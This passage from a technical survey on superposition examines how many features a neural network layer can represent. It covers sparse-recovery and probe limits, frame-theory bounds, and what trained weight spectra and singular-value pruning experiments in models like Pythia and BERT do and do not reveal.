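The results change again if the reader has to find combinations of features. A million features form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and Li and colleagues ask when a single threshold on a sum of two read vectors is enough to tell, for every pair, whether both features are on. The required width now depends on the error criterion. With the best thresholds, the example needs a width of about 9,300 for all the answers to probably be right, and about 9,800 for the expected number of wrong answers to be small. The two criteria can disagree much more. In one simulation with an extremely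 large number of features, the network made no mistakes on any of 4,096 random draws, but the exact expected number of mistakes per draw was 2.8 × 10¹⁹. The expected number is so high because, on very rare draws, a single active feature reads far too high and causes errors in its pairings with a vast number of other features.

Here are the widths for the example under the different guarantees:

| Guarantee | Inputs covered | Approximate width |
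| --- | --- | --- |
| Basis pursuit recovers the strengths, constants dropped | All with 50 active | 500 |
| Basis pursuit recovers the strengths, with constants | Typical | 990 |
| Thresholds detect every feature | Typical | 3,200 |
| Linear readings are within one half | Any one set, with 1% failure | 7,600 |
| Thresholds detect every pair | Typical | 9,300 |
| Linear readings are accurate, constants dropped | All with 50 active | 35,000 |
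| Linear readings are within one half, with constants | All with 50 active | 550,000 |

Most of these results assume random directions, but Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse fixed ones, with a ReLU after the linear map. If d directions are spread evenly in m dimensions and overlap little, about m/log d features can be active on random inputs, but only about √m on worst-case inputs. They also show that if every pair of directions has the same overlap μ, the exact worst-case limit is about 1/(2μ). An ideal set of a million directions in 4,096 dimensions would have overlaps of about 1/64 and allow 32 active features. No set with exactly equal overlaps exists for these numbers, so 32 only indicates the scale. Their guarantee for random inputs, with a 1% chance of failure, allows only about 16 for the same ideal set. Random inputs can't be harder than the worst case, so the constants in that proof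 must be loose at this size.

Real text is neither random nor designed to cause interference. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may have similar directions. Their overlap would then help a decoder on most text but make it more error-prone on "Christmas in July". A theorem for language models would need to account for how features' directions relate to which features occur together, but the guarantees above mostly assume that the two are unrelated.

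### What the widths imply for linear probes

A linear probe can still read a single feature perfectly despite these limits. Training could reserve a whole dimension for an important feature, and the probe would then read it correctly on every input. A successful probe for one feature is therefore weak evidence that the layer's other features are linearly readable.

If the layer holds its features in superposition, a probe can be accurate on nearly all ordinary text and still fail badly on particular inputs. Suppose the example layer has random feature directions and each probe uses its feature's own direction. On a typical input, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.11. Among a million features, however, the 50 that overlap most with a given feature have overlaps of about 0.064 each. If only those 50 are active, the probe outputs 3.2 for a feature that is absent. A test set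 of ordinary text would almost never contain this combination, so high accuracy on held-out text is weak evidence of how the probe behaves on inputs chosen to fool it.

The two-feature example showed that a linear probe can fail even when the feature is present. The widths above suggest that a layer could hold many features that basis pursuit would recover and no linear probe could, because sparse recovery needs much less width than linear reading. The type of probe also matters. In the two-feature example, a linear classifier would rarely be wrong, even though a linear estimate of the feature's strength is poor.

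Vompa argues that standard sparse autoencoders share the limits of linear probes, because their first half is one linear map followed by a simple function. A better encoder might find features that standard ones miss. To test this, Vompa replaced the activations at one layer of the language model Qwen3-4B with reconstructions that used at most 32 dictionary directions. With a standard encoder, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.100 from 1.983. With an encoder that picks one direction at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next, it rose by 0.041. But another iterative encoder, which adjusts all the coefficients together, did worse than the standard one, with a rise of 0.132 after 16 rounds. Vompa attributes the difference to the model's few very large coefficients, which suit the one-at-a-time method. The choice of encoder clearly affects the results, but the experiment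 doesn't show how many features, if any, a linear probe can't find.

### Finite precision

In the weakest sense, a layer "holds" a set of features if different combinations of active features produce different activations. With unlimited precision, one dimension can hold any number of on/off features in this sense. If the features' directions are the numbers 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the activation is a number whose binary digits show which features are active. The representation is linear because the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, and the feature matrix has rank 1.

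Real activations have limited precision. Shi and colleagues give the corresponding count. If each entry of the activation lies between −R and R, and a decoder can distinguish two values only when they differ by at least δ, the layer has at most

(1 + 2R/δ)ᵐ

distinguishable states. With 16 bits per entry, an activation of width 4,096 carries at most 65,536 bits. If every combination of on/off features could occur, the layer could hold at most 65,536 of them. Sparsity relaxes this limit enormously. There are about 2⁷⁸² ways to choose 50 features from a million, so specifying the active set takes about 782 bits, or just over 1% of what the activation can carry.

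Precision therefore does not limit the example layer, but codes that come close to the precision limit are fragile. Li and colleagues describe a nonlinear code that uses only 2k dimensions, or 100 in the example, and from which thresholds can read every pair of active features. Its entries are the coefficients of a polynomial with a root for each active feature. Some of these coefficients are very large, and the differences between right and wrong answers are small by comparison, so a little noise would ruin the code.

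### Computing new features

So far the layer has only had to preserve features. A network also has to compute new ones, for example turning "this is a question" and "this is about dogs" into "this is a question about dogs". Adler and Shavit show that this is much more expensive. In their setting, a network of width m receives on/off features in superposition and must output d′ new features, also in superposition. Each new feature is the AND of two input features, and a list specifies which pairs to combine and in what order. Their limit is

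d′ at most of order m²/log m.

For a width of 4,096, ignoring constants, this is about 2 million features. The number of features a layer can merely represent grows exponentially with m.

The proof counts the possible tasks. Each list of pairs defines a different function, so a network that can learn any of them needs a different setting of its weights for each. Specifying one list takes at least order d′ log d′ bits. A network with a constant number of m × m weight matrices and a constant number of bits per weight has only order m² bits, so m² must be at least order d′ log d′.

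Adler and Shavit apply the same argument to networks that only rearrange their features, moving each feature's strength to another feature's direction. A million features have 1,000,000! possible rearrangements, so specifying one takes about 18.5 million bits. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, so at one bit per entry it couldn't cover all the rearrangements. With 16 bits per entry, the limit rises to about 12 million features.

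The limit still holds if the network is allowed some mistakes. Suppose it may be wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, where that fraction is less than one half. The proof then uses only functions that differ from one another on more than twice that fraction of inputs. No single setting of the weights can approximate two of these functions within the allowed error, so the network still needs a separate setting for each.

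Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit, with a width of order √d′ log d′. When each input feature appears in few pairs, the construction assigns each new feature a random group of neurons and connects both of its input features to that group. A bias of −1 keeps these neurons at zero unless both inputs are on, and later steps remove the noise from overlapping groups. Adler and Shavit report that later work found the same mechanism in small networks trained in the usual way. But the basic construction allows only two active inputs, and extending it to k active inputs multiplies the width by a factor that includes 2ᵏ. For 50 active features, 2ᵏ is about 10¹⁵, so the construction gives no reason to expect the example layer to reach 2 million features.

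Shi and colleagues stress that the limit also applies to networks that must be able to learn any task in a large family. A network that computes one particular function can be much narrower. They describe a construction by Kaarel Hänni and colleagues that computes the AND of every pair of d features at once with a width of about √d, ignoring logarithms, for a fixed number of active features. Applying the m² limit to that many outputs would wrongly suggest a width of about d. There is only one such function, so the network doesn't need any bits to specify which one it computes. A trained language model also computes one particular function, but we don't know how much of that function is arbitrary in the way a random list of pairs is.

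### Where rank comes in

Rank alone determines only the number of independent directions. In the other formulas for how many features a layer can hold, if the feature directions span only r of the m dimensions, r replaces m. The number of features still depends on how many are active at once, how much error is acceptable and what the decoder can do. An attention head that reads the residual stream through 128 dimensions has r = 128 for everything that passes through it. For sparse recovery, a small r mainly limits how many features can be active at once, because the required width grows in proportion to the number of active features, k, but only logarithmically with the total number of features, d.

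Other parts of the spectrum do enter one of these results. For unit feature directions and random inputs, the guarantee of Ivanitskiy and colleagues covers an expected number of active features of up to

s × (1/(8 ln(2d/δ)) − μ/6),

where s is the stable rank of the feature matrix and δ is the chance of failure. Stable rank is highest, at m, when the directions spread evenly over all the dimensions. But this is a sufficient condition for a reader that uses each feature's own direction. In the construction with two added dimensions, we can choose the shared component so that every two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9. The stable rank of the feature matrix is then only about 1.1, yet the other read vectors recover the features as accurately as before.

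The weight matrix's rank is the one that matters for computing new features, and only because it determines the number of free parameters. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million free parameters at full rank and about 1.03 million at rank 128, so by the counting argument a layer restricted to rank 128 can distinguish far fewer tasks.

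## What does the spectrum of the feature directions determine, and can it count features?

In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, unlike in a language model, we know the feature matrix. The input is a list z of d feature strengths, each of which is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. An m × d matrix F compresses the list into m numbers, h = Fz. The same matrix, transposed, then expands them again, followed by a bias b and a ReLU:

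z′ = ReLU(FᵀFz + b)

Training adjusts F and b to bring z′ close to z. Column i of F is the direction of feature i. If we can't determine the number of features from the singular values of F here, we are even less likely to determine it from the spectrum of a language model's weights.

### The least possible overlap

Suppose for now that every feature direction has length 1. The overlap of two features is the inner product of their directions. The total squared overlap is the sum of the squares of these inner products, counting each pair in both orders. In a linear version of the toy model, this sum equals the interference term in the loss.

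With more features than dimensions, the total has a minimum above zero. Shi and colleagues derive it from the d × d table of inner products, FᵀF:

1. The diagonal entries are all 1, so they add up to d. The sum of a matrix's diagonal entries equals the sum of its eigenvalues, and the nonzero eigenvalues of FᵀF are the squared singular values of F. The squared singular values therefore add up to d.
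2. The squares of all the entries in the table add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues.
3. At most m eigenvalues are nonzero. For a fixed sum d, their squares add up to the least when all m are equal to d/m, which gives d²/m.
4. The diagonal accounts for d of this total, and the overlaps make up the rest.

Therefore

total squared overlap ≥ d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m.

For five features in a plane, the minimum is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. The regular pentagon reaches it because each of its five directions is at 72° to two others and at 144° to the remaining two, and these four squared overlaps add up to 1.5. Sets that reach the minimum have m equal singular values and are called tight frames.

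Dividing the minimum by the d(d − 1) ordered pairs gives the least possible mean squared overlap. The largest overlap can't be smaller than the square root of this mean, which gives the Welch bound:

largest overlap ≥ √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))).

The three colour directions from the previous section meet the Welch bound exactly, at one half. The pentagon's largest overlap is 0.81 in size, above its bound of 0.61. Ivanitskiy and colleagues explain that a set meets the bound only if it is a tight frame and all its overlaps have the same size.

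For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is 0.0156. Random directions have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, and the minimum possible is only 0.4% lower. When features greatly outnumber dimensions, even the best arrangement has barely less mean squared overlap than a random one.

### An exact formula with the participation ratio

We can replace the inequality with an equation by using the participation ratio P of the feature matrix. For unit directions, its numerator is d² and its denominator is the sum of all squared entries of FᵀF. So

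total squared overlap = d²/P − d.

P can't exceed m, and setting P = m gives the lower bound. If the directions have length 1 and we know how many there are, the spectrum of the feature matrix therefore determines total interference in this sense.

Can we turn this around and use P to limit the number of features? Suppose the mean squared overlap may not exceed ε². The mean is (d/P − 1)/(d − 1), and solving for d gives

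d ≤ (1 − ε²)/(1/P − ε²) when P is below 1/ε².

When P is 1/ε² or more, the criterion sets no limit at all. As features are added at a fixed P above 1, the mean squared overlap rises towards 1/P but never reaches it, so a tolerance of 1/P or more admits any number of them. For ε = 0.1, the limits are:

| Participation ratio of the feature matrix | Most features allowed |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 11 |
| 50 | 99 |
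| 80 | 396 |
| 90 | 891 |
| 99 | 9,801 |
| 100 or more | No limit |

Near the threshold, a small change in P or in the tolerance greatly changes the maximum number of features. With P = 2,048, the formula allows at most about 11,300 features at a tolerance of 0.02, but any number at 0.023. We have no independent reason to choose one tolerance over the other, so we can't use the formula to estimate the number of features.

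The criterion is also lenient, because the average overlap can be small even when some pairs overlap heavily. If 120 features are assigned to 60 perpendicular directions, two to each, then P = 60 and the mean squared overlap is 1/119, which satisfies ε = 0.1. But every feature has exactly the same direction as one other feature, and no decoder can tell the two apart.

Total overlap also doesn't determine the error of a linear decoder. Suppose the feature strengths are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. If each feature's read vector is its own direction, the total squared error equals the total squared overlap, which is 7.5 for the pentagon. Shi and colleagues show that the best read vectors reduce the error to d − m, here 3. For the pentagon, the best read vectors are the five feature directions shortened to 0.4 of their length, so the decoder underestimates every feature but picks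 up much less interference. The error of the best linear decoder depends on the feature matrix only through its rank. For sparse features and a nonlinear decoder, the error depends on much more, as the previous section showed.

### Fractions of a dimension

A total says nothing about how features share the space. To measure how much of a dimension each feature has, Elhage and colleagues define its fractional dimensionality:

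Dᵢ = ‖fᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (fᵢ · fⱼ)²,

where the sum includes the feature itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others scores 1. For unit directions, the score is 1 divided by 1 plus the feature's squared overlaps with the others, so each feature in an opposite pair scores one half. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call the same quantity capacity and prove that its sum over all features can't exceed the number of dimensions.

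The sum of the fractional dimensionalities also can't exceed the rank of the feature matrix F. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proves this using the frame operator, the m × m matrix S = FFᵀ. Its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of F, and they measure the features' total squared length along each of its perpendicular axes. A feature's leverage score is its squared length after the space is rescaled along these axes so that the features are spread evenly over all the dimensions they span. The leverage scores add up to the rank, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that each feature's fractional dimensionality is at most its leverage score, which gives the bound.

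The two sums are equal only if every feature direction is an eigenvector of S. For example, if two unit directions are 60° apart, each feature scores 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so the total is 1.6, less than the two dimensions they span. Neither direction is an eigenvector, because each has one component along the line halfway between them, where the eigenvalue is 1.5, and another perpendicular to that line, where the eigenvalue is 0.5.

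Scherlis and colleagues prove that when a set of features reaches the maximum, the features split into groups that occupy mutually perpendicular subspaces, so features interfere only within their own group. The features in each group are spread evenly over their subspace.

Trained toy models often come close to this. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The features clustered at a few values of fractional dimensionality, which correspond to regular shapes:

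| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Eigenvalue of the frame operator | Fractional dimensionality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 4/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 5/2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 8/3 | 3/8 |

A square antiprism is a cube with one face twisted by 45°. The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, which is to find how electric charges that repel one another settle on a sphere. The toy model is similar because overlap between features raises the loss, although negative overlap does not when the model has a ReLU and only one feature is active.

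The shapes depend on the features being alike. With five features in a plane, each active 5% of the time, the model formed a regular pentagon. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature more frequent, the others moved away from it. When they made it much rarer, its vector shrank to zero and the other four features formed two opposite pairs. They suspected that the geometry was at least partly specific to their toy model.

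Later work supports that suspicion. Scherlis and colleagues studied a network that computes a weighted sum of squared features. Like the ReLU model, it gave the most important features a dimension each and ignored the least important, but the rest shared one large group. Within a group, a feature's squared length is proportional to its fractional dimensionality. This proportionality suits the quadratic model's loss, so a single group works well. Using many small groups requires the fractions in each to add up to a whole number, but it lets the model scale each group freely, which seems to help the ReLU model.

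The regular shapes also matter less in larger models. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the ReLU model on 10,000 equally frequent features, about 50 of them active at a time. Models below a critical width left out some features, whose directions had near-zero length, and gave the rest directions of nearly equal length. Wider models represented all 10,000. With d features, k of them active on average, the critical width grows like k log(d/k), the same order as the width needed for sparse recovery. The researchers predicted the loss well by treating interference as random noise, using only the minimum mean squared overlap from the Welch bound and without assuming a particular shape.

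### Rock, paper, scissors and a coin

Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the frame operator with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a horizontal plane, while "heads" and "tails" point up and down the vertical axis. All five directions have length 1:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
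| y | √3/2 | −√3/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The table of inner products shows the two groups as separate blocks only if we list each group's features together. The frame operator is a sum with one term per feature, so it doesn't depend on the order. Here it multiplies every vector in the plane by 3/2 and every vector on the axis by 2.

Ivanov and colleagues define a feature's spectral measure as the share of its squared length that lies in each eigenspace of S (here, the plane and the axis). The measure of "rock" lies entirely on the eigenvalue 3/2, and that of "heads" entirely on 2. A feature's fractional dimensionality is its squared length divided by its average eigenvalue under this measure, which gives 2/3 for "rock" and 1/2 for "heads". The five features' fractional dimensionalities add up to 3, the maximum.

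The squared singular values of this feature matrix are 2, 3/2 and 3/2, so P is 25/8.5, or 2.94. The identity gives a total squared overlap of 3.5. Spreading the features evenly over all three dimensions would reduce this total to 3.33, so a set of features can reach the maximum total fractional dimensionality without having the minimum total overlap.

Ivanov and colleagues then tested how closely trained toy models approach the maximum. They trained 3,200 models, each with 1,024 equally important features, using 32 widths from 16 to 512, 50 levels of sparsity and two random seeds. In nearly all of them, the fractional dimensionalities added up to almost exactly the width, and most features lay almost entirely in one eigenspace. At high sparsity the total fell slightly short, and some features spread over several eigenspaces. The feature matrices still had full rank, so unused dimensions didn't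 cause the shortfall.

Whether a total fractional dimensionality near the maximum is good evidence that training has organised the features depends on the width. For m features and width d, random unit directions have a total of about dm/(d + m). With 1,024 features and a width of 16, that is already 98% of the maximum, so a total close to 16 is little evidence of this. At a width of 512, random directions reach only 67%, so a total near the maximum is good evidence.

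The spectral measure describes features that we have already found, because computing it requires the feature directions as well as the eigenvalues. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that they confirmed the near-maximal totals only in toy models, whose decoder is the transpose of the encoder. They also acknowledge that nobody has directly measured whether the features of real models concentrate in single eigenspaces.

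### Two features or five?

The regular pentagon of unit vectors has the frame operator

S = 2.5 × I,

where I is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. Now take just two perpendicular vectors, each of length √2.5. Their frame operator is also 2.5 × I. Both feature matrices have the singular values 1.58 and 1.58, but one represents five features in superposition and the other represents two features without any overlap. No function of the singular values can distinguish them, and neither can any function of the whole frame operator.

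This is not a special property of pentagons. Multiply any feature matrix F on the right by a matrix Q whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1. Since QQᵀ = I,

(FQ)(FQ)ᵀ = FQQᵀFᵀ = FFᵀ.

Q can have more columns than rows, so FQ can have more features than F. For example, dividing the pentagon's matrix by √2.5 gives a Q that turns the two long vectors into the five unit vectors. *A brief introduction to Hilbert space frame theory and its applications* (2015) includes the general result that, for any frame operator with m positive eigenvalues and any k ≥ m, some set of k feature vectors of equal length has that frame operator. The spectrum therefore sets a minimum number of features, equal to the rank, but no maximum.

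The spectrum also limits the lengths the directions can have. *Constructing finite frames of a given spectrum and set of lengths* (Cahill, Fickus and colleagues, 2011) describes a way to build every set of vectors with a given spectrum and given lengths. Such a set exists exactly when the squared lengths add up to the sum of the eigenvalues and, for every k, the k largest squared lengths add up to no more than the k largest eigenvalues do. For the pentagon's spectrum, the squared lengths can be any that add up to 5, with none above 2.5, so a hundred directions of length about 0.22 could have the same spectrum as the pentagon's five.

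Even when the number of features is fixed, the spectrum doesn't determine the angles between them, which affect interference. The corners of a cube and those of a suitably proportioned square antiprism both give eight unit directions with three eigenvalues of 8/3. The cube's directions form four exactly opposite pairs, while the antiprism has none.

Reversing a direction doesn't change the frame operator either, because fᵢfᵢᵀ stays the same when fᵢ changes sign. The feature matrices (1, −1) and (1, 1) therefore have the same single singular value, √2. A ReLU decoder recovers sparse features almost perfectly with (1, −1), as the earlier two-feature example showed, but with (1, 1) both features produce the same activation, so no decoder can determine which is on. Ivanov and colleagues state that an evenly spread set with one more feature than dimensions must be a simplex, the family that includes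 the opposite pair, the triangle and the tetrahedron. For unit directions, this is true only up to such reversals, which can change whether the network can recover the features.

### Knowledge that would restore the count

If we know that every feature direction has length 1, the squared singular values add up to the number of features, because their sum equals the sum of the squared lengths. This gives 5 for the pentagon and rules out the two long vectors. If we only know that the squared lengths lie between 0.5 and 2, a sum of 5 could come from anywhere between 3 and 10 features.

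Elhage and colleagues used this method in their toy model, where training gives represented features a length of about 1 and the others a length of about 0. The sum of squared singular values therefore roughly equals the number of represented features. The count is approximate because the model also learns negative biases to suppress small interference, and adjusts the lengths to compensate.

The common measures of effective rank don't depend on a matrix's overall scale, so they discard the sum of the squared singular values, which this method needs. Effective rank, stable rank and the participation ratio all equal 2 for the pentagon, for the two long vectors and for a hundred unit directions spread evenly over a plane. They also stay at 2 when the toy model's pentagon collapses into two perpendicular opposite pairs, whereas the sum of the squared singular values falls from 5 to 4, correctly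 showing the loss of a feature.

Guo and colleagues count features with a participation ratio computed from the squared lengths of the feature matrix's columns. This ratio is 5 for the pentagon and 2 for the two long vectors. Computing it requires the columns, so it doesn't help when we have only the singular values. It is also lower than the number of represented features if their lengths are unequal, as they were when Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others.

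In a language model, the length of a feature's direction is ambiguous. An activation contains the product of a feature's strength and its direction, so doubling the direction's length and halving the strength leaves the activation unchanged. Shi and colleagues note that directions can at best be identified from activations up to order, sign and scale. Setting every direction's length to 1 would make the sum of squared singular values of the feature matrix equal the number of features by definition, but we would need to know the directions, and hence the features, to construct that matrix. The problem doesn't arise in the toy model because its designers fix the range of the strengths.

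### From the feature matrix to a layer's weights

In a language model, the matrix we can inspect is the weight matrix W of a layer that takes the activation h = Fz as input. The layer computes Wh = WFz, so feature i has the direction Wfᵢ in the output before any nonlinear function. The feature matrix becomes WF, and the frame operator becomes WSWᵀ.

W can remove features. Its null space consists of the inputs it sends to zero, so a feature whose direction lies there has no effect on the layer's output. Suppose a layer reads only the x-coordinate in the rock, paper and scissors example. "Heads" and "tails" become 0, and "scissors" becomes −1. "Rock" and "paper" both become 1/2, so the layer's output doesn't distinguish them. The activation still distinguishes all five features, and in a transformer other layers can read it from the residual stream.

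Small singular values shrink features instead of removing them. If W keeps the plane unchanged and multiplies the vertical axis by 0.1, the coin features come out one tenth as long. They may still matter, because their strengths may be large or a later layer may amplify them.

Unequal singular values also change the angles between features. Consider two perpendicular features along (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a weight matrix that multiplies the second coordinate by 0.1. The outputs point along (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.98, so they overlap almost completely. Another matrix could make them perpendicular again. More generally, *A brief introduction to Hilbert space frame theory and its applications* proves that if two sets of features each span the whole space, some invertible matrix transforms one set so that it has the same frame operator as the other.

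The spectra of W and F can therefore differ in any way. In the last example, W has singular values 1 and 0.1 and a participation ratio of 1.02, whether its inputs contain the two perpendicular features, the five features of the pentagon or a thousand features with evenly spread directions. If W is the identity matrix, its two singular values are equal even when all the feature directions are almost the same.

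Ivanov and colleagues say that their spectral measure applies to arbitrary weight matrices. It can be computed for any matrix, but it treats the columns as features. The columns of an up-projection correspond to the coordinate axes of the residual stream, which are arbitrary. Rotating the stream leaves WWᵀ unchanged but changes the columns and their spectral measures. In a down-projection, each column is the direction in which one neuron writes to the stream, so the results describe neurons, which may not correspond to features.

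If W has rank r, all the directions Wfᵢ lie in r dimensions, so their fractional dimensionalities add up to at most r. For an attention head that reads the stream through 128 dimensions, the total is at most 128, however many features the head receives. If it receives a million features and we rescale their output directions to length 1, the Welch bound implies that some pair overlaps by at least 0.088, compared with 0.0156 in the full stream of 4,096 dimensions. We have to assume the number of features in this calculation because the spectrum of W does not determine it.

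## How do the spectra of trained weights differ from random ones, and what changes them?

A weight matrix's spectrum can show how far training has moved the matrix from its random start, though it does not determine how many features the layer receives. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the range of singular values to expect from an untrained matrix, so values outside that range suggest learned structure. Staats and colleagues applied this test to three language models: BERT, Google's 2018 model for filling in missing words; Pythia-410M, from a family that the research group EleutherAI released with checkpoints from throughout training; and Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same dimensions as the Llama 3 model described earlier.

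### Values above and below the random range

Most earlier work had looked for learned structure only among the largest singular values. Staats and colleagues found departures from the random range at both ends. In block 10 of the two newer models, these were:

| Matrix | Pythia-410M | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query | Above the range | Above the range |
| Key and value | Above | Above and below |
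| Attention output | Neither | Neither |
| Up-projection | Above and below | Above and below |
| Gate (Llama's second MLP input matrix) | No such matrix | Above and below |
| Down-projection | Above and below | None below |

Part of this pattern comes from the shapes of the matrices. The random range of a square matrix starts at zero, so no singular value can fall below it. The query and attention-output matrices are square in both models, and so are Pythia's key and value matrices. Llama's key and value matrices are 1,024 by 4,096, because several heads share them. Their random range starts at a third of its upper edge, so singular values can fall below it. A network might use such small values to make a layer less sensitive to one input direction than to the others.

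Staats and colleagues then tested whether the outlying singular values were related to the data. They ran text through each model, recorded the inputs to a layer, and computed the covariance matrix of these activations. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the activations vary without being correlated. They scored each input singular vector of the weight matrix by its largest inner product with any of these eigenvectors. In BERT's 768 dimensions, a random direction would score about 0.12. In the up-projection of BERT's block 10, the singular vectors at both ends of the spectrum scored above 0.5, and the scores fell sharply inside the random range. The attention-output matrix of Pythia's block 10 had no outliers, and its singular vectors had no notable overlap with the eigenvectors.

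This is good evidence that the outliers reflect the data. It is weaker evidence that they matter to the model, because the score uses the best match among all the eigenvectors, including those along which the activations hardly vary.

In Pythia's checkpoints, the largest singular directions of every matrix type already overlapped with the activation directions after 1,000 training steps. The overlap grew in the query, key and value matrices but later faded in the attention-output matrix. The smallest singular directions of the MLP matrices began to overlap only late in training. Block 20 had many more large outliers than block 2, which Staats and colleagues attribute to stronger gradients near the output.

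In Pythia's block 15, the largest singular directions of the attention-output matrix overlapped with the activations, so the matrix is not random everywhere. Elsewhere, it may look random partly because of how training happened to split each head's value–output product between the value and output matrices.

### Deleting a tenth of the spectrum at a time

*Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory* (2023) treats a trained weight matrix as a learned part plus a random part. If the small singular values come from the random part, removing them should do little harm. The paper removes the singular values below the upper edge of the random range without reducing the network's accuracy.

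Staats and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia. They sorted each matrix's singular values by size into ten equal groups. They then set one group to zero in every matrix of one type, such as the query matrices, and measured the model's perplexity on a collection of books. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss per token, so higher is worse.

Deleting the largest tenth of the singular values did the most damage for every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, deleting smaller singular values did steadily less damage. The attention-output matrices were less sensitive overall. In the up- and down-projections, however, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting groups from the middle.

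A short calculation shows how this can happen. Deleting a singular value σ with input direction v changes the layer's output by a mean squared amount of

σ² × (mean squared activation along v).

Pythia's MLPs are four times as wide as its residual stream, so the smallest singular values of an untrained up-projection are about a third of the largest. A direction with a third of the top singular value contributes as much to the output as the top direction if the activations along it are three times as large. In the final version of their paper, Staats and colleagues add a linear random-matrix model to explain how the direction of a small singular value can carry more information than that of a larger one.

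Singular values inside the random range may also be essential. Staats and colleagues trained two small classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. One was trained normally and reached 53.5% accuracy. The other had its first two layers frozen at their random starting values and reached 46%. They then deleted singular values making up 80% of the total from the first two layers of each. The normal network still scored about 50%, but the one with frozen layers fell to random guessing because its later layers had learned to use fine details of the random layers' output. The random range can therefore help locate what training changed, but it doesn't reliably show which singular values can be removed without harming accuracy.

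### Small singular values after fine-tuning

Earlier pruning results seemed to conflict. Some researchers found small singular values essential, while others improved language models by removing them. Staats and colleagues noticed that the first group had fine-tuned their models (trained them further on a particular task) before pruning, while the second had evaluated pruned models without fine-tuning.

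To test whether this explained the conflict, they used BERT and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. They deleted a tenth of the singular values from every matrix except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning. Deleting the largest tenth severely reduced accuracy in both cases. Deleting the smallest tenth before fine-tuning made no measurable difference across five random seeds, but deleting it afterwards sharply reduced accuracy. After fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum.

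Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works largely through the small singular values. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because fine-tuning can repair the damage from deleting those values beforehand but not afterwards. The small values could therefore have been equally important in both models. The Pythia results also suggest this, since deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values in the MLP matrices did damage without any fine-tuning. A cleaner test would compare the damage from deleting small values in the original model and in the fine-tuned one, with no training after either deletion.

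Staats and colleagues also warn that pruning small singular values could erase a model's alignment, the training that makes it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They did not test this. Their fine-tuning experiment taught BERT to answer yes/no questions, so it does not show whether safety training changes the same part of the spectrum.

The smallest directions may also hold things a developer would want to remove. *Shortcuts in the Tail* applies the decomposition to weight differences instead of whole weight matrices, and reports that removing the smallest singular directions of these differences made models rely less on misleading shortcuts in the data.

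### The heavy-tailed account

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney developed a more ambitious theory of trained spectra, which they call heavy-tailed self-regularisation. It concerns the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values. In a random matrix these stop at a sharp upper edge. In a well-trained layer, according to the theory, their density falls off gradually, as a power law:

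density ∝ λ^(−α).

The exponent α measures how quickly large eigenvalues become rare, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. For each tenfold increase in size, the number of eigenvalues above that size falls tenfold at α = 2 and a thousandfold at α = 4.

Martin and Hinrichs (2025) claim in *SETOL* that averages of the exponent α and related quantities, computed without any training or test data, track the test accuracy of pretrained vision and language models. They also claim that the α of a single layer can show whether that layer is badly trained. Researchers have used these per-layer exponents to set each layer's learning rate and pruning level. In the theory, the ideal value is α = 2, which Martin and Hinrichs describe as a boundary between generalisation and overfitting.

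An exponent of 2 would have an odd effect on the measures of effective rank. If it held for the whole spectrum, the i-th largest eigenvalue would be proportional to 1/i and the i-th largest singular value to 1/√i. For a matrix of width 4,096, this gives:

| Measure | Random square matrix | Power law with α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective rank | 3,297 | about 3,140 |
| Participation ratio | 2,048 | about 48 |
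| Stable rank | 1,024 | about 9 |

Stable rank falls by a factor of more than 100, while effective rank falls by only 5%. These numbers are only illustrative, because in real layers at most the upper tail follows a power law. But they show that two researchers could disagree about whether the same trained layer had "collapsed" just because they had chosen different measures.

In *SETOL* (semi-empirical theory of learning), Martin and Hinrichs try to derive the exponents from statistical mechanics. Earlier work had only observed them. The theory is semi-empirical because it combines a derivation with quantities measured from real networks. They tested its assumptions on a three-layer network and found good agreement. In large models, α agreed well with a second measure of layer quality from the theory. This agreement is limited support, because both measures come from the same spectra and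 could agree even if neither predicted accuracy.

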